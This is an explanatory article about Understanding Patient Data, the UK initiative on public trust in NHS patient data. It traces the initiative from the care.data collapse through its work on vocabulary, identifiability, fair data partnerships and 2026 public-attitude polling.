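# Understanding Patient Data: the initiative on NHS data and public trust founded at Wellcome

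## Why Understanding Patient Data was created

Understanding Patient Data (UPD) is a small British initiative that works on how National Health Service (NHS) patient data is used beyond a patient's own care. Its staff explain these uses, study what the public thinks of them, and take the findings to policymakers and the organisations that hold the data. The Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation that funds health research, set UPD up in 2016. The NHS Confederation, a membership body for NHS organisations, has hosted it since April 2023. UPD says it covers the whole of the UK, but the events that led to its creation took place mostly in England, where a national plan to collect family doctors' records, called care.data, had just collapsed.

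### Patient data and secondary use

Patient data includes the diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, referrals and hospital admissions that health service staff record in order to treat people. Secondary use means using this data for any other purpose, such as medical research, planning services or checking that one NHS body has invoiced another correctly. For example, Nicola Perrin, who led UPD at the start, wrote in an article for health managers that patient data had been used to show that whooping cough vaccination is safe for pregnant women (Perrin (2017), in *Understanding patient data*).

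Much of this happens without anyone asking the patient. Researchers often cannot say in advance what they will want to study in a set of records, and work such as monitoring drug safety needs data on most of the population, including people who would never answer a letter asking for consent. The English courts have held that passing on anonymous data does not breach confidence, and section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows the authorities to set aside the duty of confidentiality for some uses of identifiable records. But Dame Fiona Caldicott, the psychiatrist who then advised the government on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, wrote in her *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016) that patients can hardly have consented to uses they cannot anticipate, under procedures they cannot understand.

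### care.data, 2013 to 2016

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, announced care.data in 2013. Hospitals had been sending data to a central collection since the 1980s, but no national database held the records of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Under the new scheme, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), a public body later renamed NHS Digital, would extract data from GP practices every month and link it to hospital records. According to *Care.data and access to UK health records*, by Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, the scheme would have collected diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure, along with each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender. It excluded handwritten notes and some sensitive subjects, including HIV status, abortion and fertility treatment.

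GPs had two conflicting duties. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 obliged them to hand over the data, while the Data Protection Act obliged them to tell patients first. In August 2013 they received a letter giving them eight weeks to inform patients, with no extra money or staff. They protested, and NHS England took over the task with a £2 million campaign. In January 2014 it sent a leaflet to 26.5 million households. The leaflet was not addressed to anyone by name and sometimes arrived tucked inside takeaway menus. It had no opt-out form, so anyone who wanted to refuse had to speak to their GP practice. An official oversight panel had advised that the leaflet was not fit for purpose, but by then it was at the printers. In a BBC poll that February, 29% of 860 adults recalled receiving one. The figure probably understates how many arrived, because people forget leaflets, but the scheme treated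 silence as agreement and so depended on people knowing they could refuse.

Critics then raised two objections. The first was to the word "anonymous", because much of the data on offer to outside users would have been pseudonymised, meaning that a code replaces the direct identifiers. The code is there so that an analyst can follow one person's treatment over several years, but a long and detailed history also makes it easier for anyone with other information about that person to identify them. The second objection was to who would get the data. Approved applicants could include companies, and in February 2014 the HSCIC admitted having sold patient data to insurers. According to Presser and colleagues, its audit that April showed 347 releases of pseudonymised data and 75 of identifiable data, to 160 organisations, 56 of them in the private sector.

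The identifiable records that had been released came mostly from hospitals. None came from care.data, because its upload of GP records never took place, as The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared* points out. But the organisation that released the identifiable records was also going to hold the GP records.

NHS England paused the scheme on 18 February 2014 after criticism from Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, and two doctors' bodies, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. The Wellcome Trust wanted researchers to have access to such records but welcomed the delay. Perrin, then its head of policy, said that systems for sharing records "need to be trusted and understood by everyone". Parliament then restricted releases to purposes that benefit health care, and NHS England chose four areas,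 with 265 practices and two million patients, in which to test better ways of telling people about the scheme.

Patients could meanwhile register two kinds of objection. A Type 1 objection kept identifiable data from leaving the GP practice for purposes other than the patient's own care, and a Type 2 objection was meant to stop the HSCIC passing identifiable data on. By April 2016, 2.2% of more than 56 million patients had a Type 2 objection on record, according to the HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, England* (2016). The Register (2016) put the number at 1.2 million people. A month later, NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016) counted 1,461,877 Type 1 codes in GP records. The two totals cannot be added together because many people will have registered both objections, and the Type 1 figure counts codes, so a patient with records at two practices may appear twice.

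For about two years the Type 2 objections had no effect, because the HSCIC had collected them without a working system for acting on them. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, had to issue a formal direction to make the HSCIC uphold them from 29 April 2016. NHS England closed care.data that July. The Department of Health's ministerial statement, *Review of health and care data security and consent*, attributed the closure to Caldicott's proposal for a consent model that went further than the one planned for care.data.

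### Why a lawful scheme lost public support

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, argue that care.data failed because it never obtained a social licence, even though Parliament had authorised it and its defenders could point to real benefits. A social licence is society's acceptance of an activity, and it rests on expectations that go beyond what regulation requires. The concept comes from the sociology of professions and from studies of industries such as mining, where a company may hold every permit it needs and still face years of local opposition.

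"The social licence for research: why care.data ran into trouble" gives three reasons for the scheme's difficulties. The first is that care.data offered poor "warrants of trust", the signs from which people judge that someone is looking after their interests. Earlier research had found that people who join medical studies seldom rely on the detail of a consent form, and instead take the form as a sign that the process is properly run. Low public awareness might therefore have mattered little if the signs had been good. But the leaflet people received looked like junk mail, explained the benefits but not the risks, and named care.data only when directing readers to a website. The second reason is that the scheme changed the GP's role. Patients confide in a doctor on the understanding that what they say stays among the people treating them, and monthly extraction of data conflicted with that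 understanding. The third is that it was unclear whether the scheme served the public good, since its six official aims included economic growth as well as better care.

This is an interpretation, and Carter and colleagues did not interview people who had objected. They also acknowledge that most of the research they draw on concerns volunteers for particular studies, who may differ from NHS patients in general. Nearly 98% of patients registered no Type 2 objection, but so few recalled the leaflet that this is hard to read as approval. Still, the interpretation fits the sequence of events better than a purely legal explanation does, because the scheme's legal basis did not change in the weeks when it lost support.

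Carter and colleagues distinguish dialogue that can change a scheme from "awareness-raising" and from publicity for decisions already made. If they are right, clearer leaflets would not have been enough to repair the damage. They point to Scotland, where researchers and officials had drawn on public engagement to develop rules for linking health data within existing law.

### The Caldicott review and the National Data Opt-out

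Hunt had asked Caldicott in September 2015 to propose new security standards and a simpler model of consent. Her team took evidence from doctors, researchers and campaigners, ran eight focus groups with the public and surveyed more than 400 patients and service users online. People mostly expected the NHS to share their records for their own care. They disagreed about other uses and were particularly suspicious of marketing and insurance.

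The National Data Guardian considered asking patients to opt in but decided against it. Her focus groups generally supported using data for research and for running services, and both need records covering a large part of the population. She therefore recommended a new opt-out. Patients would state their choice once, and every health and care organisation would respect it unless the law required disclosure or there was an overriding public interest. The opt-out would not cover data de-identified to the privacy regulator's standard. This exclusion made the system workable for researchers, but it meant patients could not use the opt-out to stop companies using their de-identified data.

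She also asked for a fuller conversation with the public, which the review described in two ways that do not quite match. One recommendation was that the case for data sharing "still needs to be made to the public", which assumes the case is good. The foreword called for a dialogue in which people could find out who uses their data and why. UPD inherited both the task of making the case and the task of holding the dialogue.

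The National Data Opt-out lets people in England stop their confidential patient information being used for research and planning. The government introduced it on 25 May 2018 and gave health and adult social care organisations until 31 July 2022 to comply, according to its *Approval standards and guidelines*. Sheffield Teaching Hospitals' *National Data Opt Out* explains that "confidential patient information" means two types of information joined together, in practice something that identifies the person and something about their health or care. People can opt out online or in the NHS App, and NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* says their choice is stored against their NHS number, even after death, unless they change it. Someone who has opted out can still join a particular study by giving explicit consent, which takes precedence.

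### A two-year project

Care.data had left people who worked with patient data nervous about discussing it. In UPD's own evaluation of its first two years (Understanding Patient Data, 2018), interviewees from charities, research and government described fear and hesitancy, and no organisation had clear responsibility for explaining the subject. Among the public, only a third of people felt they had a good understanding of how the NHS uses patient information, according to 2016 Wellcome research reported in Science|Business' *UK* (2017).

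Wellcome responded by setting up a small team for two years. Perrin, Wellcome's head of policy since 2007, left that post to run it. Wellcome shared the cost with the Department of Health, Public Health England and two public research funders, the Medical Research Council and the Economic and Social Research Council. The team launched its website on 6 April 2017 at a meeting of more than 100 people from charities, patient groups, the NHS, universities and industry.

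Understanding Patient Data's *Annual Report 2016-2017* lists seven aims. Five were about explaining patient data: to give objective evidence on its uses, benefits, risks and safeguards, help people with choices such as the opt-out, work with journalists, join up other engagement projects, and develop "advocates who can champion the responsible use of data". The other two were to analyse public attitudes for the NHS and the Department of Health, and to look ahead to new technologies. The first materials included 70 case studies and a set of pictures showing how identifiable different kinds of data are.

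The website was for professionals who talk to the public about data, "rather than the public themselves", partly because a handful of staff could not hold a conversation with the whole country. Perrin also wanted advocates among doctors and nurses, the most trusted professionals in the UK, as Science|Business reported. The drawback was that UPD would reach most patients through people who might be sceptical themselves or have their own reasons to want the data used.

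Simon Denegri, a sympathetic observer who sat on UPD's advisory group and had sat on care.data's programme board, noticed a related problem at the launch. In *Is a better public debate about patient data on the horizon?* (2017), he wrote that some of the specialists in the room found it hard to give up their technical language. He thought UPD's biggest test would be getting the healthcare and research community to think and behave differently, as well as communicate differently.

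### Trust and trustworthiness

That test concerns more than public understanding. Trust is an attitude people hold towards an organisation, whereas trustworthiness depends on whether the organisation is competent and honest and keeps its promises. A patient who registered a Type 2 objection in 2014 and thought no more about it was wrong to trust the HSCIC, because the objection had no effect. A better leaflet might have increased such trust without making the objections work. Caldicott had this distinction in mind when she wrote that the system needed to "demonstrate trustworthiness".

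UPD's early work leaned towards explanation and, to some extent, persuasion. The first of the three messages it encouraged others to use was that patient data could help save lives. Under Natalie Banner, who led UPD later in its years at Wellcome, its stated purpose became making uses of data "visible, understandable and trustworthy", in the words of her CogX conference biography, *Natalie Banner*. Good explanation can do much to make uses of data visible and understandable, but whether they are trustworthy depends on the organisations that hold the data and decide who may have it, so UPD could pursue that aim only by pressing them to change what they did. UPD now says it brings patients' questions and concerns to those decision-makers and encourages them to build more trustworthy systems.

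This was a change in emphasis. Advising the NHS was one of UPD's aims from the start, and it still publishes free explanatory material. But in 2017 it approached professionals mainly as people who could pass a message on to patients, while under the later mission it also asked whether those in charge of the data deserved to be believed.

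## Finding words and pictures to explain patient data

The professionals UPD hoped would explain patient data to the public used different terms for it. They might describe the same record as "pseudonymised", "key-coded", "masked" or "de-identified for limited disclosure". UPD made choosing the words one of its first jobs, and commissioned the consultancy Good Business to devise and test terms that both patients and professionals would understand.

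### The 2017 vocabulary study

Good Business began with a workshop of language experts from outside health, including a speechwriter, a data journalist, a science writer and a linguist. They proposed new terms and images, but were told not to change anything that already worked. Good Business then tested the proposals in phone calls with people close to the subject, including NHS staff, the National Data Guardian's office and the privacy campaigners medConfidential. The last stage was 12 one-hour focus groups, six with members of the public and six with nurses, GPs, practice managers, hospital specialists and dentists. Participants said what each term brought to mind, sorted examples into categories and marked the terms with ticks and crosses. Understanding Patient Data (2017) published the scores, some of which are below.

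| What the term describes | Recommended | Ticks / crosses | Rejected | Ticks / crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject as a whole | Patient data | 49 / 20 | Health information | 7 / 56 |
| Use for the patient's own care | Individual care | 95 / 7 | Direct care | 4 / 74 |
| Other uses | Improving health, care and services through research and planning | 59 / 15 | Purposes beyond direct care | 2 / 75 |
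| Data that identifies someone | Personally identifiable | 67 / 26 | Identifiable | 13 / 33 |
| Data about one person, without identifiers | De-personalised | 97 / 10 | De-identified | 13 / 45 |

Most people thought "health information" meant a leaflet for them, but the researchers meant facts about them. "Personal care" failed because it suggested washing and home helps, and "research, planning and development" made one person think of house-building. For figures that combine many people, "anonymous" scored better than "anonymous grouped", but Good Business recommended the longer term because nobody who heard "anonymous" thought of a group. UPD chose "anonymous". Most people immediately understood the pictures, which were a clear photograph, a pixelated one and a group of silhouettes.

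People ticked the words they liked, but the sorting exercises are a better guide to what they understood, and those results were more mixed. Good Business described a database of blood pressure readings in which codes replaced names, NHS numbers and dates of birth. Eight of the 12 groups correctly called it de-personalised, but three called it anonymous, which overstates the protection. On commercial use, nine groups agreed that a drug company studying the long-term effects of its own medicine was "improving health, care and services", one disagreed and two were unsure. Understanding Patient Data reports on its current advice page that people felt all the examples fell under the phrase, although three groups did not agree that this one did.

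### The spectrum of identifiability

UPD used the pictures to explain the spectrum of identifiability, which runs from data about a named person to data that cannot be traced to anyone. UPD's *Identifiability Demystified* (2017) divides this spectrum into three categories. An invented patient, Margaret Ellis, illustrates how they differ. She is 67, lives in Leeds, and develops muscle pain after starting a statin, a common medicine for lowering cholesterol.

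Her GP's record is personally identifiable because it contains her name, address, date of birth and NHS number, several of which would each be enough to identify her. A list of her medicines with only her NHS number attached would also be personally identifiable.

An analyst de-personalises the record by deleting the name and address, swapping the NHS number for a code and replacing the date of birth with an age band. The remaining row describes patient 40718, a woman aged 65 to 69 in Leeds who started a statin in March and reported muscle pain in April. UPD compares this to a blurred photograph, in which a viewer can see a particular person but cannot tell who it is. A researcher can use the code to add her later prescriptions to the row and see whether the pain stopped when the dose changed.

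The anonymous version gives only counts. For example, a table might show that 212 women aged 65 to 69 in Leeds reported muscle pain within a year of starting a statin. Margaret is one of the 212, but no row describes her individually, and UPD considers such data safe to publish openly.

A count is not anonymous if it is small enough to identify someone. If Margaret were the only woman of her age in Leeds with a particular rare inherited disease, the table would show a 1, and anyone who knew her diagnosis would know that the 1 referred to her. UPD therefore does not class data about small groups or rare conditions as anonymous.

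The greater danger for the coded row is that someone links it to other data. Suppose the row also records that patient 40718 entered hospital with a broken hip on 9 May, and a local newspaper reports that Margaret Ellis, 67, broke her hip in a bus crash that day. If no other woman in her age band came in with the same injury, someone who reads both can identify her and see the rest of her medical history. Specialists call this jigsaw identification. The campaign group medConfidential illustrates it in *NHS #4 'Anonymisation'* with a study of sun damage in red-headed men aged 40 to 45 in Devon and Cornwall, where each added detail reduces the number of people it could be. UPD responds that controlling who sees the data, and where, matters as much as removing details from the record.

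### "De-personalised" and data protection law

In the 2017 explainer, UPD grouped de-personalised and anonymous data together as "anonymised", citing a code of practice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator. Data protection law divides data differently, applying to any information about a person who is identifiable, directly or indirectly. In its guidance, the ICO tells organisations to judge whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote", considering who might try, what skill and money they would need, and what technology they could use.

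Coded data often fails that test. UKRI's *Identifiability, anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2021), guidance from the national research funding body, states that "pseudonymised is not the same as anonymous". Loughborough University's *How identifiable is your data?* explains that an organisation holding both the coded data and the means of reversing the code is still handling personal data. Margaret's row is therefore personal data for a hospital that keeps the key. Whether it is personal data for a researcher without the key depends on what else the researcher can obtain.

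"De-personalised" accurately describes what the analyst did to the record, but a reader could easily conclude that the result is no longer personal data. That matters to patients as well as lawyers, because the National Data Opt-out does not apply to properly anonymised data. NHS Digital's *Patient data and confidential patient information*, guidance for staff deciding whether to apply opt-outs, warns that deleting the NHS number or other demographic details does not make data anonymous. It refers staff to UPD's website for more information.

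Understanding Patient Data announced a new version of the spectrum in its *Annual Report 2017-2018*, partly to stop people mistaking "de-personalised" for a legal category. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, had made the question more pressing. According to its *Annual Report 2019-20*, the team then updated the explainer to deal with the "nuances around 'personal data'" under GDPR.

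Understanding Patient Data also returned to the technical word. In 2021, when a new plan to collect GP records had revived public concern, it commissioned a public guide to pseudonymised data, though it still called "pseudonymisation" a "technical, unclear and off-putting term". It now advises journalists to use the word where they need precision and to follow it with a plain explanation. The three pictures remain in use, and other organisations have borrowed them. One of these, the surgeons' association BAOMS, tells its readers that "de-personalised" is not a legal term. The pictures have lasted better than "de-personalised", probably because a photograph can be more or less blurred, whereas a label suggests that data is either personal or not.

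### Stories, a citation and animations

UPD also gave professionals case studies and messages to use alongside the vocabulary. The 70 case studies covered different diseases and uses of data, and became the most visited part of the website. UPD paired the message that patient data could help save lives with two others: that organisations should keep the data safe and secure, and that everyone should be able to find out how it is used.

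Another tool came from the patient group use MY data, which had written a "data citation", a standard line in which researchers acknowledge that their work depends on patients' data. UPD publicised it, and organisations including the Medical Research Council, the National Institute for Health and Care Research and Genomics England adopted it. Using the citation became a condition of access to cancer registry data. At a conference in 2018, the patient advocate Richard Stephens pinned postcards of the citation to research posters that lacked it, according to UPD's evaluation that year.

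In 2018, UPD tried to reach the public more directly with six short animated films, made with 12 partner organisations and the design agency Brickwall. The films showed what happens to patients' data after events such as a heart attack or a dementia diagnosis. Patients, clinicians and members of the public reviewed the scripts. Between March and May the films had over 1.5 million views, against a target of 245,000.

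The same evaluation found that, on average, 49% of Facebook viewers watched past 10 seconds and nearly 10% got beyond halfway. Most views were therefore too short to follow a patient's story, let alone the safeguards. At least 22 medical research charities shared the films on Twitter, but UPD had no baseline measure of public attitudes for checking whether anyone's understanding had changed.

### The National Data Opt-out campaign

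The vocabulary reached its largest audience through the NHS. When the opt-out began in May 2018, its public campaign was called "Your NHS data matters". By UPD's account, NHS England and NHS Digital used its recommended language wherever they could in their communications. They also put its text on commercial access and data security directly into the campaign website, fact sheets and guidance for professionals.

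This has some outside support. The National Data Guardian (2017) had already written that data can help "improve health, care and services through research and planning", which is almost exactly UPD's phrase. It is unclear whether the wording made the opt-out easier to understand. UPD acknowledged in 2018 that nobody could measure how the public would have received the programme without its help.

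### When to explain, and how much

In a 2020 project called How To Talk About Data, UPD and the design agency COMUZI explored when patients might want to hear about data at all. Earlier work had assumed that people would listen once the words were right. They interviewed health professionals and members of the public, then built prototypes, including a letter that explained the use of data alongside a patient's blood test results. People were more interested when the information helped them understand their own condition, particularly when their care was changing. UPD reported that several small explanations caused less anxiety than one long one, and that more detail prompted more questions. UPD did not test the resulting design ideas at the scale of a national leaflet, but the finding about small explanations counts against relying on a single mailing, as care.data's campaign did.

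In 2024 UPD worked on vocabulary again, this time for the controlled computer systems in which approved researchers analyse data without taking it away. These are called secure data environments (SDEs) or trusted research environments (TREs), names that mean little to a patient. UPD commissioned Research Works to study how to explain them, and published the language research in May and an animation in October. Understanding Patient Data's *Annual Report 2024-25* puts the cost of the research at £13,627, about a third of what UPD paid for its study of GP records.

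That larger study dealt with the Single Patient Record (SPR), a planned record for everyone in England that would bring together each patient's health information, test results and letters from across the health service. The government announced it in October 2024, and patients would see it through the NHS App, according to Digital Health's *Public favours tiered system of access for single patient record*. At present each GP surgery controls its own patients' records, and hospitals and other services keep separate ones.

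Qa Research surveyed 1,104 people in England that same October for Understanding Patient Data's *Public Perspectives on GP Record Data* (2025). It surveyed 1,000 through an online panel and the other 104 face to face, to include people unlikely to answer online. Another 40 people joined online workshops, and 20 of them came back to help design an explanatory resource. Qa Research also held a few interviews with people who did not use the internet.

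The survey asked people whether, alongside their GP record, there was a single national record containing all the data the NHS had collected about them. No such record existed, but 61% said yes and 18% did not know. UPD has since summarised this as 61% believing that an SPR already exists, but the question did not use that name, and some people may have been thinking of the systems that already let hospitals see parts of a GP record. Either way, an announcement that the NHS will create a single record will puzzle many of those who think they already have one.

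The survey also found that 57% could not recall their GP surgery giving them any information about how it stored, used or shared their data. As with the care.data leaflet, some will have forgotten a notice they did receive. A single record under national control was preferred by 61%, and one controlled by their surgery by 29%, but 78% thought information about the record should come from the surgery. While 31% wanted information without having to ask, 45% wanted it available on request and 24% wanted none.

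*Understanding health data security in direct care* (Harkness, Adeyeye and colleagues, 2025), also published in May, was a much smaller but more detailed study. It brought together 47 people from the four UK nations for five-hour workshops. In groups of four or five, they discussed invented data breaches and criticised existing leaflets and news stories. Fifteen of them then helped design an animation and infographics, and six experts checked the facts. Participants wanted to know who was responsible for protecting their records, whether anyone would tell them about a breach, and what they could do after one. Some became anxious when they discovered how little they knew, and some suspected that organisations were hiding things from them.

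### Explanation and persuasion

A critic could say that this work on language served to make people comfortable with uses of data they might otherwise refuse, and there is evidence for that reading. Perrin's complaint about words like "pseudonymised" was that they "do not help build confidence", rather than that they were inaccurate. UPD's stated aims for the 2018 animations included creating reassurance. Even the phrase "improving health, care and services" implies that the research will succeed. One health professional in the 2016 focus groups suggested "changing" instead, and dismissed a version ending in "for everyone" as true "only in a utopia".

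UPD's later research gives it a practical reason not to rely on reassurance alone. When Qa Research gave people a list of things they might want to know about their GP data, 61% chose who can access it and 54% chose how it is protected. The benefits to patients and the NHS came last of the six topics, at 43%, although benefits had been the first of UPD's three messages. Participants in Harkness and colleagues' security workshops accepted that no system is free of risk and wanted to see both the risks and the protections. Emma Morgan, UPD's research manager, quoted one who warned that people "may be upset later if they are not informed". UPD's *2025/26 Annual Report* concluded that people want visible accountability and realistic explanations, "not reassurance alone". The workshops concerned data used for patients' own care, so they are weaker evidence about research and planning, but the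 GP survey supports the same conclusion.

UPD has changed its advice accordingly and now tells communicators to describe the steps that protect data and never to promise that data is "secure", since nobody can guarantee it. UPD says in its latest annual report that "objectivity does not mean neutrality", and it wants patient data to be used, provided the use is responsible and benefits the public.

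An accurate explanation can also change minds, so it is hard to separate informing people from persuading them. In the GP workshops, people worried less once the moderators told them that most uses of patient data beyond their own care rely on de-identified data. That reassurance is fair if people also learn that someone can occasionally trace a row like Margaret Ellis's back to her. Leaving this out repeats the mistake critics found in care.data's use of the word "anonymous".

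## What the public accepts from companies and AI

A patient who is satisfied that nobody can identify her from her record may still object to a company making money from it, and better wording could not settle that objection. UPD began looking at technology within months of launching its website and held a workshop on the subject in June 2017. The following month the ICO, the privacy regulator, ruled on a dispute that became the standard British example of how an AI company should not obtain NHS records.

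### DeepMind and the Royal Free

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given the records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warned staff when a patient might be developing acute kidney injury. The ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law in how it supplied the records for testing, partly because it had told patients too little and they would not have expected this use. Doctors could go on using the app, and the ICO did not rule on whether it was good for patients.

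UPD commented on DeepMind's medical division, DeepMind Health, and gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence. In April 2018 the committee warned that another controversy like the one at the Royal Free could keep the NHS from adopting AI. The warning gave hospitals a reason to avoid scandals but no guidance on which deals the public would think fair.

### Foundations of Fairness

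UPD studied that question with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. A letter to the health secretary prompted the project, NHS England shared the cost, and the results appeared in March 2020 as *Foundations of Fairness*. *What do people think about 'fair' uses of data* (2020), by the public engagement company Hopkins Van Mil (HVM), describes the research. HVM began with round tables for 30 patient representatives. It then held citizens' juries in London, Leeds and Taunton, in which 60 people heard evidence and deliberated, and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,095 people.

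Participants cared more about whether the arrangement was fair than about who used the data. They worried that a company might take far more value than it gave back, that one hospital or region might keep the benefits, and that officials might make important decisions without explaining them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New research evidences accountability, transparency and public participation* (2020) reported that they would support outside organisations using the data only if patients across the UK benefited, and that short-term income for the NHS was not enough.

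If a hospital trust in Leeds let a company train scan-reading software on its patients' scans, the company might pay the trust a fee or let it use the finished software for free. Either deal could benefit the trust, but a patient in Taunton would gain nothing from the first, and her hospital might have to pay full price for the software under the second. A discount for every NHS hospital would come closer to what the jurors wanted.

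Understanding Patient Data reported that 81% of survey respondents wanted the benefits of data partnerships spread across the NHS, 82% expected the NHS to publish information about them, and 74% thought the public should be involved in decisions about how NHS data is used. But 63% did not know that the NHS gave third parties access to data. In a later blog post, Understanding Patient Data described the 63% as unaware of access by "private sector organisations", which is narrower, since third parties also include universities and charities.

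The juries are weaker evidence on whether people want such partnerships at all. Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness* quotes an account of the method, according to which jurors "were not deliberating on whether or not data access partnerships should exist", only on how to run them fairly. Natalie Banner of UPD or Reema Patel of the Ada Lovelace Institute introduced the subject, and jurors watched a filmed statement from the Office for Life Sciences, the government unit that works with the health industry. This design was sensible for writing rules, because the partnerships already existed, but it means the juries can't be cited as a vote in favour of commercial access.

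The report's main themes were accountability, transparency and public participation, and it made six recommendations for best practice. When an MP asked for the government's view of them, the health minister Nadine Dorries replied in March 2021 that the Centre for Improving Data Collaboration was working with UPD to "operationalise the findings", according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2021). The centre was a national unit that advised NHS organisations on data deals. Dorries did not commit the government to any particular recommendation.

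In 2023, three years after *Foundations of Fairness*, NHS England published guidance on data partnerships and fair returns. UPD thought the public still had too little say in deciding what was fair, and called the guidance "a missed opportunity" to argue for more transparency and public involvement. Large majorities in its survey had asked for both. UPD also wanted NHS England to explain to researchers how it would value different uses of data.

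### Deciding what counts as a public benefit

People repeatedly made their support conditional on public benefit, so someone has to judge whether a proposal offers any. UPD and the National Data Guardian therefore commissioned a second public dialogue from Hopkins Van Mil, published in 2021 as *Putting Good into Practice*. Participants would accept a wide range of uses of data, including some commercial partnerships, if the benefits were clear, meaningful and proportionate.

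The National Data Guardian drew on the dialogue in guidance issued in December 2022 for organisations deciding whether to use or release data. Under the guidance, they should look for a net good, which is a benefit to the public or a section of it that outweighs the risks. The benefit can be indirect or far in the future. A drug company's safety study could therefore qualify even though the company hopes to profit from it, but a project likely only to increase sales could not.

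This is a firmer guide for a committee than a general feeling about companies. But it does not define how much profit is too much, and two careful committees could disagree about the scan-reading software in Leeds.

### What people said in 2026

In July 2026 Understanding Patient Data (2026) published its first State of the Nation report, which combined more than 100 British sources with its own polling and media analysis. UPD concluded that public confidence depends on clear public benefit, trusted organisations, visible governance and real public influence over decisions. The jurors had wanted similar things six years earlier. UPD describes the link between support and public benefit as one of the most stable findings in the field.

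The polling company Kantar questioned 1,279 people aged 16 and over across the UK in May. Support varied a good deal depending on the organisation or project.

| What people were asked about | Support |
|---|---|
| A single joined-up NHS patient record | 53% |
| NHS partnerships with research organisations | 47% |
| NHS partnerships with universities | 46% |
| NHS partnerships with charities | 44% |
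| NHS partnerships with pharmaceutical companies | 42% |
| NHS partnerships with technology companies | 35% |
| NHS partnerships with Palantir | 35% |
| Using patient data to develop AI and digital tools | 35% |

No kind of partnership, even with universities, had majority support. Since the previous poll in February and March, support had fallen from 53% for research organisations and from 48% for pharmaceutical companies, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026).

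UPD's headline was more positive, saying that 89% of people are comfortable with the use of their personal health data. Kantar had offered three answers: 40% said they were comfortable, 49% said it depended on the situation, and 11% said they were not comfortable. The 89% combines the first two groups, so it includes someone who would help a university study cancer but would refuse a technology company. A campaigner could just as easily combine the last two and report that 60% withhold general approval. UPD does state the condition beside the headline, and few people refused outright. The 49% is still the most useful figure, because these people's answers depend on what the NHS does.

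Confidence that the NHS has strong protections for health data fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026. UPD reports the change as statistically significant. If both polls had about 1,279 respondents, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than four points, and the fall would still be larger than ordinary sampling error if the first poll had covered only 500 people. This calculation treats an online panel as a random sample, which it is not. One possible cause of the fall is that in April someone offered the data of half a million participants in UK Biobank, a large research study, for sale in China. Kantar conducted its interviews about three weeks after the news broke.

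NHS England found a much higher figure in 2024, when 83% trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure. UPD warns against comparing the two figures, because its question let people answer "unsure" and 27% did. About a fifth answered negatively in each survey, so much of the difference comes from people with no firm view, whom NHS England asked to choose.

### The opt-out puzzle

In the same poll, 27% believed they had opted out of sharing their data. The official rate for the National Data Opt-out was 5.62% at the end of May. The poll covered the whole UK, and people in England can also use other opt-outs, but these differences are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. UPD takes the gap as a sign that people are confused about what they have opted out of.

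UPD nevertheless describes people who opt out as better informed and more digitally engaged than average, and notes that 64% of them are confident in NHS protections, against 52% of everyone. It argues from this that opting out reflects "informed caution" more than opposition. But many of the 27% who reported opting out have probably not done so. Women were less likely than men to report opting out in the poll, whereas the official register shows that 6.4% of women and 5.0% of men have opted out. UPD's interpretation may be right about some real objectors, but a survey of people on the register would test it much better.

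Of those who remembered stories about UK Biobank, 43% said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data, and 24% said less supportive. News of stolen research data seems unlikely to have increased support. Kantar asked about stories on UK Biobank in general, without showing any, so some people may have been thinking of its discoveries. Understanding Patient Data says it is not clear why the reaction was so limited.

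### Do risk stories reach 110 times more people?

UPD commissioned Portland, a public affairs consultancy whose clients include major pharmaceutical companies, to study 15 months of British coverage up to June 2026. Portland sorted 1,329 articles by whether they would build trust or create doubt, and counted 45% as positive and 43% as negative. An accurate report of a data breach counts as negative on this scale, so a negative label does not mean that a story was unfair. The methods appendix puts the final dataset at 746 articles, which does not match the main text.

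Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) shows that Portland got its best-known result, a ratio of 110, by dividing the monthly visitors to national news websites (about 472 million) by those to healthcare trade sites (4.3 million). Adding the campaigning sites brings the first number to about 474 million and still gives a ratio of 110. The State of the Nation report describes the result as stories about risk reaching audiences 110 times larger than stories about benefits, which is not what Portland measured.

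These are visitors to whole websites, most of whom never saw an article about patient data. Many visit several sites and are counted each time, so the total is nearly seven times the population of the UK. The two sides of the comparison also mix positive and negative coverage. National outlets published 150 positive articles and 222 negative ones, but all their visitors count towards the risk side. The BMJ, a medical journal, accounts for 3.5 million of the 4.3 million visitors on the benefit side, although Portland classed 59% of its coverage as negative.

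A rough alternative is to compare articles within the national press, which ran about one and a half negative stories for each positive one. The ratio measured by readers may be higher, since BBC News and the Daily Mail were each about 70% negative and have very large audiences, but nothing in the data suggests it is near 110 to one. Portland is still right on the more modest point that good news about patient data appears mostly in specialist publications that few patients read.

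### AI in health care

AI tools that free up time for doctors and nurses had one of the widest gaps between awareness and support in Kantar's poll. Of those polled, 54% had heard of them, but only about 35% supported them (UPD gives both 34% and 35%). Support for Palantir was about the same. Healthwatch England found opinion about evenly split on AI scribes, which write up notes from a recorded consultation. UPD cites Healthwatch's finding that unease about these tools affects what patients are willing to tell their doctor.

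UPD holds that AI deserves neither special suspicion nor special treatment. People judge it as they judge any other use of data, by whether the public will benefit, whether the safeguards are adequate, and whether someone is accountable for the decision. UPD says innovation "does not get an automatic social licence", and developers of a promising technology still have to show that they meet these conditions.

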